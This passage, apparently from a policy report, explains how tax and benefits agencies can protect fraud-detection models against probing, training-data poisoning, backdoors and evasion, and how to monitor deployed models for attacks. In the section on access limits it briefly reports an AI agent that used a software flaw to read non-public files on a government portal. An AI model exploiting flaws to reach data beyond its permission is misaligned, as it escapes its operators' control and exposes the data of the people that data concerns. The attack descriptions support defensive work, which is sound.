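An agency can explain the facts and legal basis of a decision without disclosing the model's weights or threshold. In the worked example, it could send the worker a letter saying that it refused her $12,500 of expenses because she had sent no receipts, citing the rule that requires them, and explaining how to appeal. She could then send the receipts or dispute the rule. The letter would not mention the $2,500 limit or her risk score.

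The worker would still not know why the agency had selected her claim or whether the model treated people like her unfairly. Auditors and courts could check, because this arrangement would give them full access to the model. That would remove the obstacle the judges faced in the SyRI case, but it might not have satisfied them, since they considered general monitoring by the data protection authority insufficient.

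The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach in a 2025 case about automated credit scoring. It ruled that merely handing over an algorithm is not an adequate explanation. If a company believes an explanation would disclose trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

However, the court also suggested telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such counterfactual explanations are the kind that helps an attacker most. An agency could reduce this risk by describing changes to the facts behind the refusal, such as "with receipts, we would have allowed the expenses", rather than changes to the score. The ruling may not apply to a model that only selects claims for an official to review. The Hague court did not decide whether a SyRI report counted as an automated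 decision, although it found that the report significantly affected a person's private life.

### Rate limits and linked applications

A rate limit restricts how often someone can submit a claim. Tax agencies already have a strict one, since people normally file one return a year, but a group can get around it by using more identities or sharing results with strangers. A limit per device or internet address would make this harder, but it would also obstruct libraries, welfare advisers and tax preparers, who submit claims for many people. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) reports that attackers with restricted access to a model use other data to replicate it.

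Delaying decisions also limits probing, but it makes every claimant wait. Ten-week waits for a first unemployment payment were already common during the pandemic, according to GAO findings reported in The Washington Times (2022).

Linking applications is more promising because the group needs many claims that appear unrelated. If the agency recognises that 18 claims share a bank account, it can hold them all, and the group loses its identities and learns little about the model. Simple links could have caught many suspect claims during the pandemic. One person used the same Social Security number to claim in 40 states, 29 of which paid, according to Labor Department figures cited by ProPublica. The Washington Times reported that investigators counted 991,793 Social Security numbers that appeared in more than one state, with payments of $28.9 billion.

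Email addresses are another simple way to link applications. Gmail ignores full stops in the first part of an address, but many government systems treat each variant as a different account. ProPublica reports that the IRS received 652 fraudulent refund applications from variants of a single address and approved about $900,000 of the $1.6 million claimed. An agency can detect these variants by removing the full stops before it compares Gmail addresses.

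A match can still have an innocent explanation, such as a couple sharing a bank account or a clerk mistyping a number. Even when claims used dead people's Social Security numbers, auditors confirmed fraud in only 52% of those they tested, according to The Dallas Express, though some of the others may also have been fraudulent. An agency should therefore treat a match as a reason for a quick check and tell the claimant how to correct an error. It also has to apply new checks to existing claims. GAO found that some states checked only new applications, so fraudulent claims they had already approved could continue.

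### Randomised selection

Reviewing 20% of all low-scoring claims would disrupt probing, but the invented agency would have to do almost 2 million reviews, ten times its capacity. It could instead randomise only near the threshold. Suppose 100,000 claims score just above the threshold, 10% of them fraudulent, and another 100,000 score just below it, 6% fraudulent. The agency now reviews a random half of these 200,000 claims instead of all those above the threshold, so its workload stays the same. It catches 8,000 frauds in this band instead of 10,000 and reviews 92,000 honest people instead of 90,000.

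Within the band, the group now gets only a random result from a probe. It can still find the band's lower edge by filing repeated claims and stay below it, but its refunds will then be smaller. The agency also gets correct labels for some claims it would otherwise have paid without examining.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* gives some idea of the cost, using a simulation based on real IRS audits for 2006 to 2014. Different methods each selected 600 returns a year.

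| Method | Under-reported tax found | Audits with little or no change |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted adjustments only | $43.6 million | 36.5% |
| Partly random, favouring high-risk returns | $41.5 million | 37.6% |
| Fully random | $12.7 million | 53.1% |

Partly random selection reduced the tax found by about 5%, a difference within the study's margin of uncertainty. The taxpayers in the data did not adapt to the selection method, so the simulation measures how randomness affects the tax found but not how well it deters probing.

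In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) analyse deterrence mathematically and propose choosing a model at random from a set for each decision. The best random mixture is never less accurate than the best single model, because a mixture may give one model all the weight. It is more accurate if even the best single model makes some mistakes under manipulation and at least two equally good models exist that nobody can game with the same change. A fraudster would then have to guess which model will score the claim. For a tax agency, one model might rely heavily on employers' reports and another on links between bank accounts.

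Randomisation is harder to defend to the people it affects. Two workers with identical claims may be treated differently, and the one under review waits longer for her money. The agency can tell her, without revealing anything about the model, that it selected her claim at random. It should also record each random draw in advance, so that an auditor can tell a random selection from an official's preference.

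## Checking training data for tampering

Claimants, employers, officials and suppliers can all influence the records that a fraud-detection model learns from. Security controls can detect changes made to those records after they arrive, but not records that were already false, so an agency also needs statistical checks for records that look wrong.

The main official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Its intended readers include US federal agencies, but it is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages them to review it. The guidance covers all kinds of AI systems and gives no detection rates for the checks it recommends.

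### Recorded origin and access limits

Provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. For a refund claim, it could include the filing channel, the tax preparer, the staff account that entered the label and the basis for that label. Recording the basis would separate claims that an official cleared from those that nobody examined.

Provenance identifies the affected records when a source turns out to be corrupt. If an agency learns that somebody stole a caseworker's password on 1 March, it can find every label entered from that account since then. But provenance does not prove that a record is true, because a false claim filed through the official website still has an accurate record of its origin.

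Limiting access reduces the number of people who could have changed the data. Alparslan would restrict who can edit the records and also who can access the software that assembles them, because whoever controls that software decides which records go into the training data.

An access list shows who had permission to change a record, so it can miss an intruder who gets in through a software flaw. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent used such a flaw to read non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. In an email to the government, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI said that the agent had created a small test file and that it had found no evidence that the agent had deleted data. The company did not mention any change to existing records.

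### A second person for label changes

Separation of duties means that no one can complete a sensitive task alone. For example, one official might propose changing a label from "fraudulent" to "legitimate" and attach the appeal decision, and a second would approve the change. The staff who train the model would not have permission to edit labels.

Approving label corrections should take a modest amount of staff time. If the invented agency from earlier sections corrects 2,000 labels a season and each approval takes ten minutes, the approvals would take about 333 hours, or two months for one person.

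If changing a label requires a second approval, a dishonest official needs an accomplice or a careless colleague to change one. This does not help when the first label is false, because a reviewer who is colluding with a claimant can clear the claim when it reaches her, and no label ever changes. To catch this, the agency would have to give a random sample of cleared claims to a different reviewer.

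### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called its hash. Changing one label among 200,000 changes the hash completely, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the agency hashes its training file on 1 June and gets the same result on 1 July, the file has not changed.

The hash cannot show whether the data was already wrong on 1 June. If a fraudster had submitted a false claim by then, or a caseworker had altered its label on 31 May, the hash was computed from the false data and will still match. An intruder who can replace both the file and the stored hash can also make them match, so the agency has to store the hash separately from the file.

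A digital signature links this check to a person. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key was used to sign this exact version. The NSA guidance recommends signing the original data and having each person who changes it sign the new version. A valid signature does not show whether the signer was an honest official, a dishonest one, or a thief who had stolen the key.

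The guidance also recommends an append-only ledger, where staff can add entries but not change or remove old ones. One way to build it is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

H is the hash function and hᵢ is the hash stored with entry i. If somebody alters entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every later one. An administrator who controls the whole ledger could recalculate them all, but the latest hash would no longer match a copy held by an outside auditor.

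Under the guidance, the agency checks the database's certificate at the start of each training run. If the check fails, the agency stops training and audits the whole database for changes. This delays the new model but is sensible, because the agency can usually keep using the old one for a few days.

### Snapshots and their timing

A snapshot is a stored, read-only copy of the exact data used in one round of training, kept so that the agency can prove what the model learned from. The agency can also compare two snapshots to list every old label that changed, then look for changes with no appeal or other explanation on file.

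A predictable snapshot date can help an attacker. The NSA guidance describes "frontrunning" attacks on Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. Someone who edits a page just before Wikipedia copies it can get false text into the copy before other editors notice. According to an analysis cited in the guidance, attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

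An insider at a tax agency could do something similar by changing 15 labels the evening before training and restoring them the next morning. The working database would then look correct, and only the snapshot or an edit log would reveal the change. The remedies proposed for Wikipedia would also work here. The agency can take the snapshot at an unannounced time, or freeze edits long enough to review the latest ones.

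Snapshots also accumulate private information about taxpayers, which the agency may later have to delete. According to the guidance, even an append-only database may need to have old material deleted. If the agency hashes each record separately as well as the whole file, it can delete one record and still verify the others.

### Reconciliation with source records

Reconciliation compares the training data with the records they came from. The agency might check stated wages against the employer's original report and each label against the official's signed decision. A match shows that the data were copied correctly, but reconciliation won't catch a false wage report from a front company, because the training data will match that report.

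The most useful check compares the training labels with a record that the suspected person cannot edit. Suppose an insider relabels old refused claims as "legitimate" so that the model will approve similar ones. The payment system, which different staff control, still shows that the agency never paid those claims. Successful appeals also change labels, but they normally lead to a payment, so this check would not flag most honest corrections.

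A computer can check all 200,000 reviewed claims if the decisions are in a structured database. If staff have to read letters, they may only manage a 1% sample, which has a 14% chance of including any of 15 altered labels (1 − 0.99¹⁵). If 6,000 labels were altered, the same sample would contain about 60 of them. Sampling by hand is therefore adequate for detecting widespread tampering, but it would probably miss a few well-chosen changes.

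### Outliers

An outlier check flags records that differ greatly from the rest. The simplest version measures how many standard deviations a value is from the average. This should easily detect a crude backdoor trigger such as the one Nassiri and colleagues used.

Outlier detection works badly against fraud that imitates honest behaviour. In the Milan bank study, Paladini and colleagues point out that the attacker's transfers were inliers, because the attacker modelled them on each victim's usual payments. The researchers compared their own countermeasure with standard adversarial training and with a defence that measures how far new records lie from a small trusted set. Neither of these existing defences brought a significant improvement against the attack, and in some cases they slightly reduced the detectors' performance.

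Removing outliers automatically can also delete the frauds the model most needs to learn from. If the invented agency dropped the most unusual 1% of its 10 million records, and known frauds were five times as likely as other claims to be dropped, it would lose nearly 3,000 of its 60,000 known frauds. The NSA guidance describes removing suspicious data before training. For a tax agency, it is safer to set suspicious records aside until an official has looked at them.

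### Duplicates

Alparslan's attack, which added wrongly labelled copies of a chosen case to the data, is easier to detect. Before each prediction, his check searched the labelled records for exact copies of the case to be scored. It found every false copy in his experiments, whether the attacker had inserted one or five, and it needed no model or threshold.

Without an attack, the check raised an alarm for 2% of cases on average. His datasets were not tax returns, but at the same rate, 10 million claims would produce 200,000 alarms, as many as the agency's entire review queue. The agency could reduce the number of claims it investigates by rescoring each of these without its duplicates and investigating only those whose result changed. Rescoring is quick with a tabular foundation model, which needs no retraining.

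Alparslan acknowledges that a false record that only resembled the target would escape detection. An attacker could, for example, change the claimed expenses by one dollar. The NSA guidance recommends fuzzy matching, which also finds near-copies. But honest claims for the same fixed benefit may differ in only a few fields, so fuzzy matching would raise many more false alarms.

The agency should look for matching records with conflicting labels and find out which label is right, rather than delete every duplicate. Correctly labelled duplicates protect against false copies and can correct the model's mistakes. In Alparslan's experiments, adding one correctly labelled copy of a case corrected 79% of the errors made by one foundation model, TabICL, and 84% of those made by the other, TabPFN.

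### Labels that disagree with their neighbours

Another check compares each training record with the records most similar to it and flags the record if most of them have a different label. It is suited to detecting attacks in which someone edits labels. Paladini and colleagues considered label-cleaning methods unsuitable for their attack on a bank, in which the bank itself assigned the labels, but an insider at a benefits agency might well be able to change the agency's labels.

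The check can wrongly flag honest claims that look like fraudulent ones. In the tree-leaf example from the section on corrupting training data, 40 frauds and 10 legitimate claims shared a leaf, which scored 0.80. If the check treated all 50 as neighbours, it would flag the 10 legitimate claims. Deleting them would raise the leaf's score to 1.00, and the model would then give that higher score to similar claims from honest people.

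An attacker who adds enough records can make the same check flag genuine frauds as errors. After the attacker added 110 similar claims labelled "legitimate", the leaf held 120 claims labelled "legitimate" and 40 labelled "fraud", so the check would flag the 40 genuine frauds. If the agency deleted them, the score would fall to zero.

Isolated false labels should be much easier to spot. Alparslan examined cases that TabICL had classified correctly. Among the 25 genuine records that the model represented as most similar to each case, an average of only 1.1 had the opposite label. A copy of such a case with a false label would therefore be labelled differently from about 24 of its 25 neighbours.

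But the false copy also changed which records the model treated as similar. When one copy was enough to reverse a prediction, an average of 20.7 of the 25 nearest genuine records had the wrong class. A neighbour check that used the poisoned model's measure of similarity could therefore miss the false label, because it would match the labels of nearby records. The agency should measure similarity on the original features, or with a model that has not seen the suspect records.

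### Tracing a score back to its records

Influence tracing starts from a suspicious result. Suppose a taxpayer reports that a thief has claimed a refund in her name, and the agency finds that its model gave the claim a very low score. Investigators want to know which training records caused that score. The influence of a record z on the score of a claim x is

I(z, x) = s(x; D) − s(x; D without z)

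where s(x; D) is the score from a model trained on the dataset D. A negative value means that the record lowered the score. An exact answer requires retraining the model without each record in turn, or 200,000 times for the invented agency's reviewed claims. With tree models, a cheaper substitute is to list the training records that most often end up in the same leaves as the suspicious claim.

Measuring the effect of one record at a time can miss a group of poisoned records. In the poisoned leaf above, removing any one of the 110 added claims raises the score by only about 0.0016, from 40/160 to 40/159, but removing them all restores it to 0.80. Investigators should therefore test sets of records with something in common, such as a bank account, a tax preparer or the official who labelled them. They can do this only if the agency has recorded where the data came from.

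TabPFN makes the search easier because it assigns a visible weight to each labelled record when it scores a case. When a single false copy reversed a prediction in Alparslan's experiments, that copy carried the largest weight of any record 83% of the time. An investigator who first checked the record with the largest weight would usually have found the copy. Scoring the claim again without it would directly test the copy's effect.

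### Testing a new batch before accepting it

The agency can train one model with a new batch of records and one without it, then compare them on a set of trusted cases that nobody could have manipulated. If the batch makes the results noticeably worse, the agency holds it back from training. Random audits are the best source of trusted cases because neither the model nor a fraudster chose them.

This test is good at catching broad damage, such as a data error that reverses thousands of labels, but targeted poisoning barely affects overall performance. Alparslan measured the two foundation models with AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. His attack changed AUC on the other cases by at most 0.001 on average, and by no more than about 0.010 on any single dataset.

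The test also fails if the trusted set contains no claims of the kind under attack, which is likely for small groups unless the agency deliberately samples more of them.

An attacker can also defeat the test by poisoning the data slowly. Paladini and colleagues describe poisoning so slow that a bank might need to collect many malicious transactions before it saw a significant loss of performance, and by then the money would be gone. If an agency accepts any monthly batch that lowers recall by less than one percentage point, an attacker could lower it by almost 12 points in a year without failing the test. Comparing each new model with one from a year-old snapshot, as well as with last month's, would reveal the accumulated loss.

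### A guarantee from 101 separate models

Unlike the checks so far, which try to find the bad records, partition-based certified defences limit the effect of those records without identifying them. The agency divides its training data into 101 separate parts and trains one model on each. Each model votes to review or pay a new claim, and the majority decides.

Each record belongs to only one part, so inserting or deleting it can change only one model and therefore one vote. Suppose 81 models vote to review a claim and 20 vote to pay it. In the worst case for the agency, every inserted or deleted record affects a different part and changes one vote from review to pay.

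| Records inserted or deleted | Votes to review | Votes to pay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 20 | Review |
| 10 | 71 | 30 | Review |
| 30 | 51 | 50 | Review |
| 31 | 50 | 51 | Pay |

Up to 30 insertions or deletions therefore cannot change the result, whichever records the attacker chooses. Likewise, if the agency observes a vote of 81 to 20 and its data contain no more than 30 inserted records, a model trained without those records would have made the same decision.

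The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- **Fixed assignment.** Each record's part must depend only on that record, for example on a permanent case number. If the agency divided a sorted list into equal blocks, one insertion could push records across many boundaries.
- **Separate training.** Developers must fix the models' settings and any random numbers in advance, without using the pooled data. Otherwise, one record could affect all 101 models.
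- **Separate features.** A feature such as the number of claims naming the same bank account combines many records, so a new claim could alter features in other parts.
- **Counting alterations correctly.** Editing a record amounts to deleting one and inserting another. If the edited version can move to a different part, the guarantee covers only 15 edits. If it always stays in the same part, the guarantee covers 30.

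Even then, the guarantee covers only whether tampering with the training data can change the decision. The 81 models may all be wrong, and a fraudster can still evade them by altering the claim itself. The strength of the guarantee also varies from claim to claim, and a vote of 51 to 50 provides no protection.

An ordinary random forest also takes a vote, but its trees usually draw their records from the same pool. On average, about 63% of the trees train on any given record, so one false record can influence most of the votes. This may help explain why Alparslan's random forests were so easy to mislead. The NSA guidance recommends combining several distinct models because poisoned data may affect only some of them. It does not mention training them on separate data, which the guarantee requires.

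A guarantee that covers thirty records is useful against an insider who can edit a few labels, but not against an organised group. If a group files 2,000 claims, each of the 101 parts receives about 20 of them. The guarantee doesn't cover an attack of that size, although the attack may still fail. Even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to withstand only 50 insertions.

To guarantee that 2,000 tampered claims could not change a decision, the agency would need at least 4,001 models and a unanimous vote. Each model would then learn from only about 15 of the agency's 60,000 known frauds, compared with about 594 if there were 101 models. Models trained on so few frauds would probably be so inaccurate that they would rarely all agree.

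A more practical option is to keep connected claims together. If the agency puts all claims naming the same bank account in the same part, they affect only one model. A group that files 2,000 claims through 25 accounts can then change at most 25 votes, which is within the limit of 30. The count of claims per account also depends on only one part, though features based on employers or addresses may still depend on several. The group can respond by opening more accounts, but each one costs money and leaves another trace.

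### Suppliers and shared databases

An agency can't inspect a supplier's data as closely as its own. The NSA guidance advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. It also tells them to check the data before accepting it and to sign the dataset on arrival. A certificate gives the supplier a reason to be careful and may help the agency in a contract dispute. But it covers only known problems, so a supplier could honestly certify a poisoned dataset.

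Suppliers can also change the training data without touching any source record. If an update to HMRC's new record-linking software wrongly merged two people, for example, the hashes of the original files would still match. An agency can guard against this by also storing hashes of the linked data and testing every update on a fixed set of records whose correct links it already knows.

Shared databases can spread a false record among several agencies. The NSA guidance suggests that developers who use web data trust an item only when many different sites carry it, because an attacker would then have to poison all of them. Agreement between agencies is weaker evidence if they copied one another. Suppose a benefits office wrongly labels a bank account as fraudulent and two other agencies import the label. A fourth agency may count three warnings when there was only one, and an honest claimant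 may have to correct the error in four places. Each imported label should therefore include the name of the agency that created it and the evidence for it.

### Pretrained models

A pretrained model, such as one that reads scanned receipts, exposes the agency to tampering in training data it has never seen. Developers often train image and language models on material from the web. Some public image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired address and replace the picture there. The guidance calls this "split-view poisoning" and estimates that an effective attack costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for one dataset.

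If the dataset's publisher provides a hash of every picture, a developer can detect and discard the replacements. An agency that buys the finished model cannot repeat that check without the training data. Checking the model file's hash confirms only that the agency received the file its supplier published, which may already contain a backdoor. The guidance therefore advises buyers to ask what data the developer used and to be cautious about models that come without assurances about that data.

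Tabular foundation models learn mostly from artificial tables, so the greater danger is tampering with the agency's own table of labelled cases. Alparslan notes that some systems retrieve only the past cases most similar to the new one. Such a system will always select an exact copy of the new claim if the table contains one.

If the model reads a live table, the agency has to apply the same controls to that table and repeat the duplicate check before every prediction. A fixed table is simpler to protect because staff can check, sign and replace it on a schedule, but it will not include new frauds until the next replacement.

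## Monitoring a model for signs of attack

Some attacks become visible only once a model is scoring claims. An agency can see what its model receives and produces every day, but proof that a particular score was wrong comes much later. In fraud detection, that proof typically takes 30 to 180 days to arrive (Solozobov, 2026, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*). Tax examinations can take more than a year.

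### What an agency can watch

| Signal | When it arrives | Attack it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Features, such as the amounts people claim | At once | Evasion by a group that changes the same entry; a combination that triggers a backdoor |
| Scores just below the threshold | At once | Evasion, or probing for the threshold |
| Share of claims flagged | At once | Poisoning or evasion if it falls; a flood of false flags if it rises |
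| Links between claims | At once | Probing and model extraction |
| Staff overrides | Within days or weeks | A flood of false flags; a dishonest official |
| Confirmed fraud, including from random audits | After months | Fraud that the model passes, by whatever method |
| Successful appeals | After months | Altered labels that make the model flag honest people |

An override is an official's decision that goes against the model, usually to clear a flagged claim. In the invented agency from earlier sections, each official reviews 800 cases a season and clears about 560 of them, with a standard deviation of about 13. An official who clears 640 stands out, although she may handle an easier type of claim. Clearing five extra claims for accomplices would go unnoticed, because a difference of five is well within the normal variation between officials.

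### The population stability index

To compare this month's scores or features with an earlier period, analysts often use the population stability index (PSI). They divide the values into bands and calculate

PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual/expected)

where "expected" is a band's share of cases in the earlier period and "actual" is its share now. The index is zero if nothing has changed. By a customary rule, which *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) attributes to Lewis, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data-quality measures in medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2.

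The rule can fail badly when the cases that matter are rare:

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 93% | 0.001 |
| Medium | 8% | 6% | 0.006 |
| High | 2% | 1% | 0.007 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.014 |

The index is far below 0.1, even though the high band has halved. This band contains the 2% of claims that the hypothetical agency flags for review, so its review queue has shrunk from 200,000 claims to 100,000. If 30% of flagged claims are still fraudulent, the agency now catches 30,000 frauds instead of 60,000.

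A much worse fall would not trigger the alarm either. If the high band shrank to 0.1% and the low band grew to 91.9%, the index would be only 0.057, even though the agency would be flagging only 10,000 claims. A band that starts with 2% of cases can lose at most two percentage points, so its decline adds little to the index until the band is almost empty. If the band empties completely, the index becomes infinite.

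*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) lists the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test alongside the PSI as a popular monitor. The test has a similar weakness because it measures only the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In the table, that gap is 0.03, at the top of the low band, and the halving of the high band does not widen it.

Some statisticians prefer alarm levels that depend on the number of cases. For the invented agency, with about 100,000 claims a day and three bands, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise an alarm at an index of about 0.00006. This test would catch the halved queue immediately, but it would also react to trivial changes. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

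The agency should therefore give the high band its own alarm and decide in advance how large a fall should trigger it. On an average day it flags 2,000 claims, with a standard deviation of about 44 from chance alone. A fall to 1,600 is far too large to be chance but could be seasonal, so the agency should compare the count with the same week of earlier seasons. Small but risky groups, such as claims based on wages from newly registered employers, need separate alarms for the same reason.

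### Attacks that leave the inputs unchanged

No monitor that uses only features and scores can detect every attack. Solozobov demonstrated this with 1.37 million Lending Club loans. He trained a simple model on loans from 2008 and monitored it on loans up to 2018, using four measures of its features, scores and confidence. In one test, he reversed the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of the loans without changing their features, and all four measures stayed the same.

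This result was certain in advance because none of the measures uses outcomes, but it matters for fraud detection. If fraud rose from 1% to 30% of claims with $12,500 of work expenses, while the number and other details of those claims stayed the same, the monitors would not detect the change. An insider's change to a label also doesn't affect the monitors until the agency retrains its model.

The monitors also raised alarms when there was no attack. With the unaltered loans, all four exceeded their limits from 2012 onwards because borrowers and lending standards had changed. This test exaggerates the problem, because an agency would normally retrain its model more often than once in ten years.

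### Drift, a change in the law or an attack

If the share of claims with large work expenses doubles from 2% to 4%, the index is the same whether more people are buying equipment to work from home (which is drift), the government has widened the deduction, or a group is filing such claims because it has discovered that the model passes them.

The speed of a change is an unreliable way to tell an attack from drift here, although a common rule of thumb treats sudden changes as a sign of attack and gradual ones as a sign of drift. A new tax law can take effect overnight, and the simulated attacker in the Milan bank study raised the stolen amounts gradually.

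Investigators can learn more by checking which taxpayers account for the change. A new law should affect taxpayers across many regions and employers, while an organised group's claims are more likely to share bank accounts, devices or tax preparers. Investigators can also compare the claims with independent records. If employers report higher expenses as well, the change is probably real, unless the employers are front companies.

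Another clue is a shift in claims after the model changes. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, point out that attackers first learn how a model behaves and then adapt their cases to it. In the earlier example, the model passed refunds of up to $2,500. If refunds cluster just below that limit, and the cluster moves to just below $2,300 when the agency lowers the limit to $2,300, somebody is probably probing the model. Honest claims can cluster at a limit too, but usually at one set by law, which doesn't move when the agency updates its model.

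Software can help investigators find the claims behind an alarm. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) describes a Feedzai tool that compares payment scores from the latest half-day with those from the previous three days. If the difference is unusually large, the tool trains a second model to tell the recent payments from the older ones, then ranks the payments and features that best separate them. As a check, it removes the highest-ranked payments and measures whether the difference shrinks.

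The tool was tested on more than 22 million real payments. Data scientists rated 100 reports without knowing which ones came from alarms and which from quiet periods. Overall, they were significantly more confident that the alarm reports described real events, but they did not find the patterns in those reports significantly clearer. For one of the two companies in the test, the difference in confidence was not significant until they saw the results of the removal check. That company's largest alarm came from the release of a new model. An agency should therefore keep a dated list of model releases, new forms and changes in the law, and check it first when an alarm occurs.

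### Comparison with a frozen model

A frozen model is a copy of an earlier version that still scores new claims but does not affect decisions. Comparing it with the current model helps investigators tell whether the claims or the model changed. If both flag fewer claims than last year, the claims have probably changed, but if only the current model does, its training data or software is the more likely cause.

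In the earlier example of newly registered employers, false labels reduced the number of flagged claims from 500 to 125 in two rounds of retraining. A frozen copy of the first model would still flag 500. If reviewers sampled 50 of the 375 claims that only the frozen copy flags, they would find about 20 frauds. That would be strong evidence that retraining had damaged the model.

Solozobov considers disagreement between models the most promising signal of hidden manipulation, but he could not test it on the public data he used. Some disagreement is normal, because a new model should detect frauds that the frozen one misses, and the frozen one becomes less accurate as it ages.

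Comparing the current model's outputs with those of an earlier version is better at detecting poisoning than evasion. A claim altered to evade the current model will often also evade an earlier version that uses the same features, in which case their outputs will match.

### Experiments on detecting adversarial drift

Sethi and Kantardzic avoided that problem by giving the second model different features. The first model made the decisions using half of the features, and the second, hidden model used the other half only to raise alarms. An attacker who probed the first model could learn to imitate honest cases on its features, but not on the hidden ones, so the two models' predictions would begin to differ.

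The researchers simulated five successive attacks on each of four datasets: artificial data, mouse movements, phishing pages and handwritten digits. The hidden model detected all five attacks on every dataset. It raised up to two extra alarms per dataset when the researchers kept the same division of features, and none when they divided the features again after each attack. An older method, which counts the cases a model is uncertain about, detected at most two of the five attacks on any dataset, because the simulated attacker had discarded such cases.

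Sethi and Kantardzic describe the delay only as minimal compared with a detector that received every correct label immediately. They confirmed each alarm by labelling the next 1,000 cases, which would take the invented agency's reviewers half a day. But half of the cases in these tests were malicious, whereas 1,000 ordinary claims to the agency would include only about 10 frauds, too few to show reliably whether the model had become worse.

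Reviewing the claims on which the models disagree should help. In a further test on artificial data, 5% of cases were malicious and the researchers could label only 5% of the cases they collected after an alarm. A random sample was 4% malicious. When they took up to half of the sample from cases on which the models disagreed, 48% of it was malicious. The design requires two separate sets of features that each predict fraud well, which an agency may not have.

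Detectors that rely on labels are also vulnerable because an attacker can corrupt the labels. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe attackers who try to make a system adapt to a false change, slow its response to a real one, or use up the time of the experts who label cases. They tested five standard detectors on 12 data streams, none involving fraud. Models that relied on these detectors still performed acceptably with 5% or 10% of labels wrong, but many came close to guessing at random as the share rose towards 25%. Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector worked much better, but they measured the accuracy of the models that relied on it rather than detection delays or false alarms.

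*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) gives a more exact delay, though for ordinary drift in a language model that answers questions. The method supplements a limited number of human labels with labels produced by another model. The error rate passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarm came about 220 steps later, at about step 500. An existing method raised the alarm at step 530. The monitor needed this time to collect enough evidence because it was designed to limit false alarms, and its false alarm rate stayed below the 15% target.

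### Planted test cases

A planted test case is an invented claim for which the agency knows the correct answer. Staff submit it to the live system along with real claims, and a separate control stops it from being paid.

Planted cases can quickly reveal an unexpected change in the model. An unaltered model normally gives an identical claim the same score each time. If a planted fraud scores 0.80 on Monday and 0.25 on Tuesday without a new release, something has changed in the model, its software or its input data. The agency should give each planted case its own bank account and address, because a feature such as the number of claims per account could otherwise change for reasons unrelated to an attack.

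The agency can also use planted frauds to check its reviewers. Putting fifty in the review queue would take about six working days of one official's time. If reviewers usually catch 45 and then catch only 30, they may be overloaded or working from poor guidance. With 250 reviewers, most would receive no planted fraud, so this check would rarely identify a single dishonest official.

Planted cases cover only the types of fraud that somebody thought to include, so they would probably miss a backdoor. The agency also has to remove these cases from the training data and keep the list of them secret, so that an insider cannot make the model treat them correctly and others wrongly.

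### Clusters of near-identical claims

Groups that reuse a successful claim often file many similar ones. To find them, the agency can round amounts to, say, the nearest $100 and count claims with the same combination of wages, expenses and filing method. It can then check whether the claims in a large cluster share accounts or devices.

Some clusters occur by chance. Suppose the agency's 100,000 daily claims fall into 20,000 combinations, averaging 5 claims each. If claims arrive independently, four or five combinations will reach 15 claims on a typical day, but fewer than one will reach 20 in a season. An alarm at 20 would be much easier to manage, but a group could avoid it by filing 10 copies a day.

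In practice, honest claims are less evenly spread. Colleagues on the same pay scale may have identical wages, and a tax preparer may enter the same standard deduction for hundreds of clients.

### Why most alarms are false

An agency that monitors 50 groups of claims on each of 100 days makes 5,000 checks a season. Suppose an attack is under way during 10 of those checks. If an alarm goes off in 8 of those 10 and in 1% of the other 4,990, it produces 8 real alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 14% of its alarms are real.

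In general, if a share p of checks coincides with an attack, the alarm detects a share d of attacks, and it goes off in a share f of the other checks, then

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When p is very small, even a low f can produce more false alarms than real ones. A stricter alarm reduces f but usually also misses more attacks, as in these invented figures:

| False-alarm rate per check | Attacks detected, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Working days needed |
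|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 250 | 3% | 777 |
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 14% | 174 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 5 | 50% | 30 |

The last column assumes that each inquiry takes three working days. Two analysts together have 200 working days in the season, enough for 66 inquiries. If 8 of those concern real attacks, the analysts can handle 58 false alarms, so the false-alarm rate must not exceed 58/4,990, or about 1.2%. The first option would leave almost three-quarters of the alarms uninvestigated. The usual limit in Pinto and colleagues' tool was the 95th percentile of past readings, so about 5% of readings would exceed it even in a stable period.

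A quick second check can improve these figures. If it confirms 80% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms, the middle option is left with about 6 real alarms and 2 or 3 false ones, so 72% are real. But the second check has to be independent of the first. In Solozobov's loan data, the same economic changes set off all four monitors, so their agreement added little information. Reviewing a few suspicious claims would be a better second check than calculating another statistic from the same scores.

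### When an alarm justifies stopping the model

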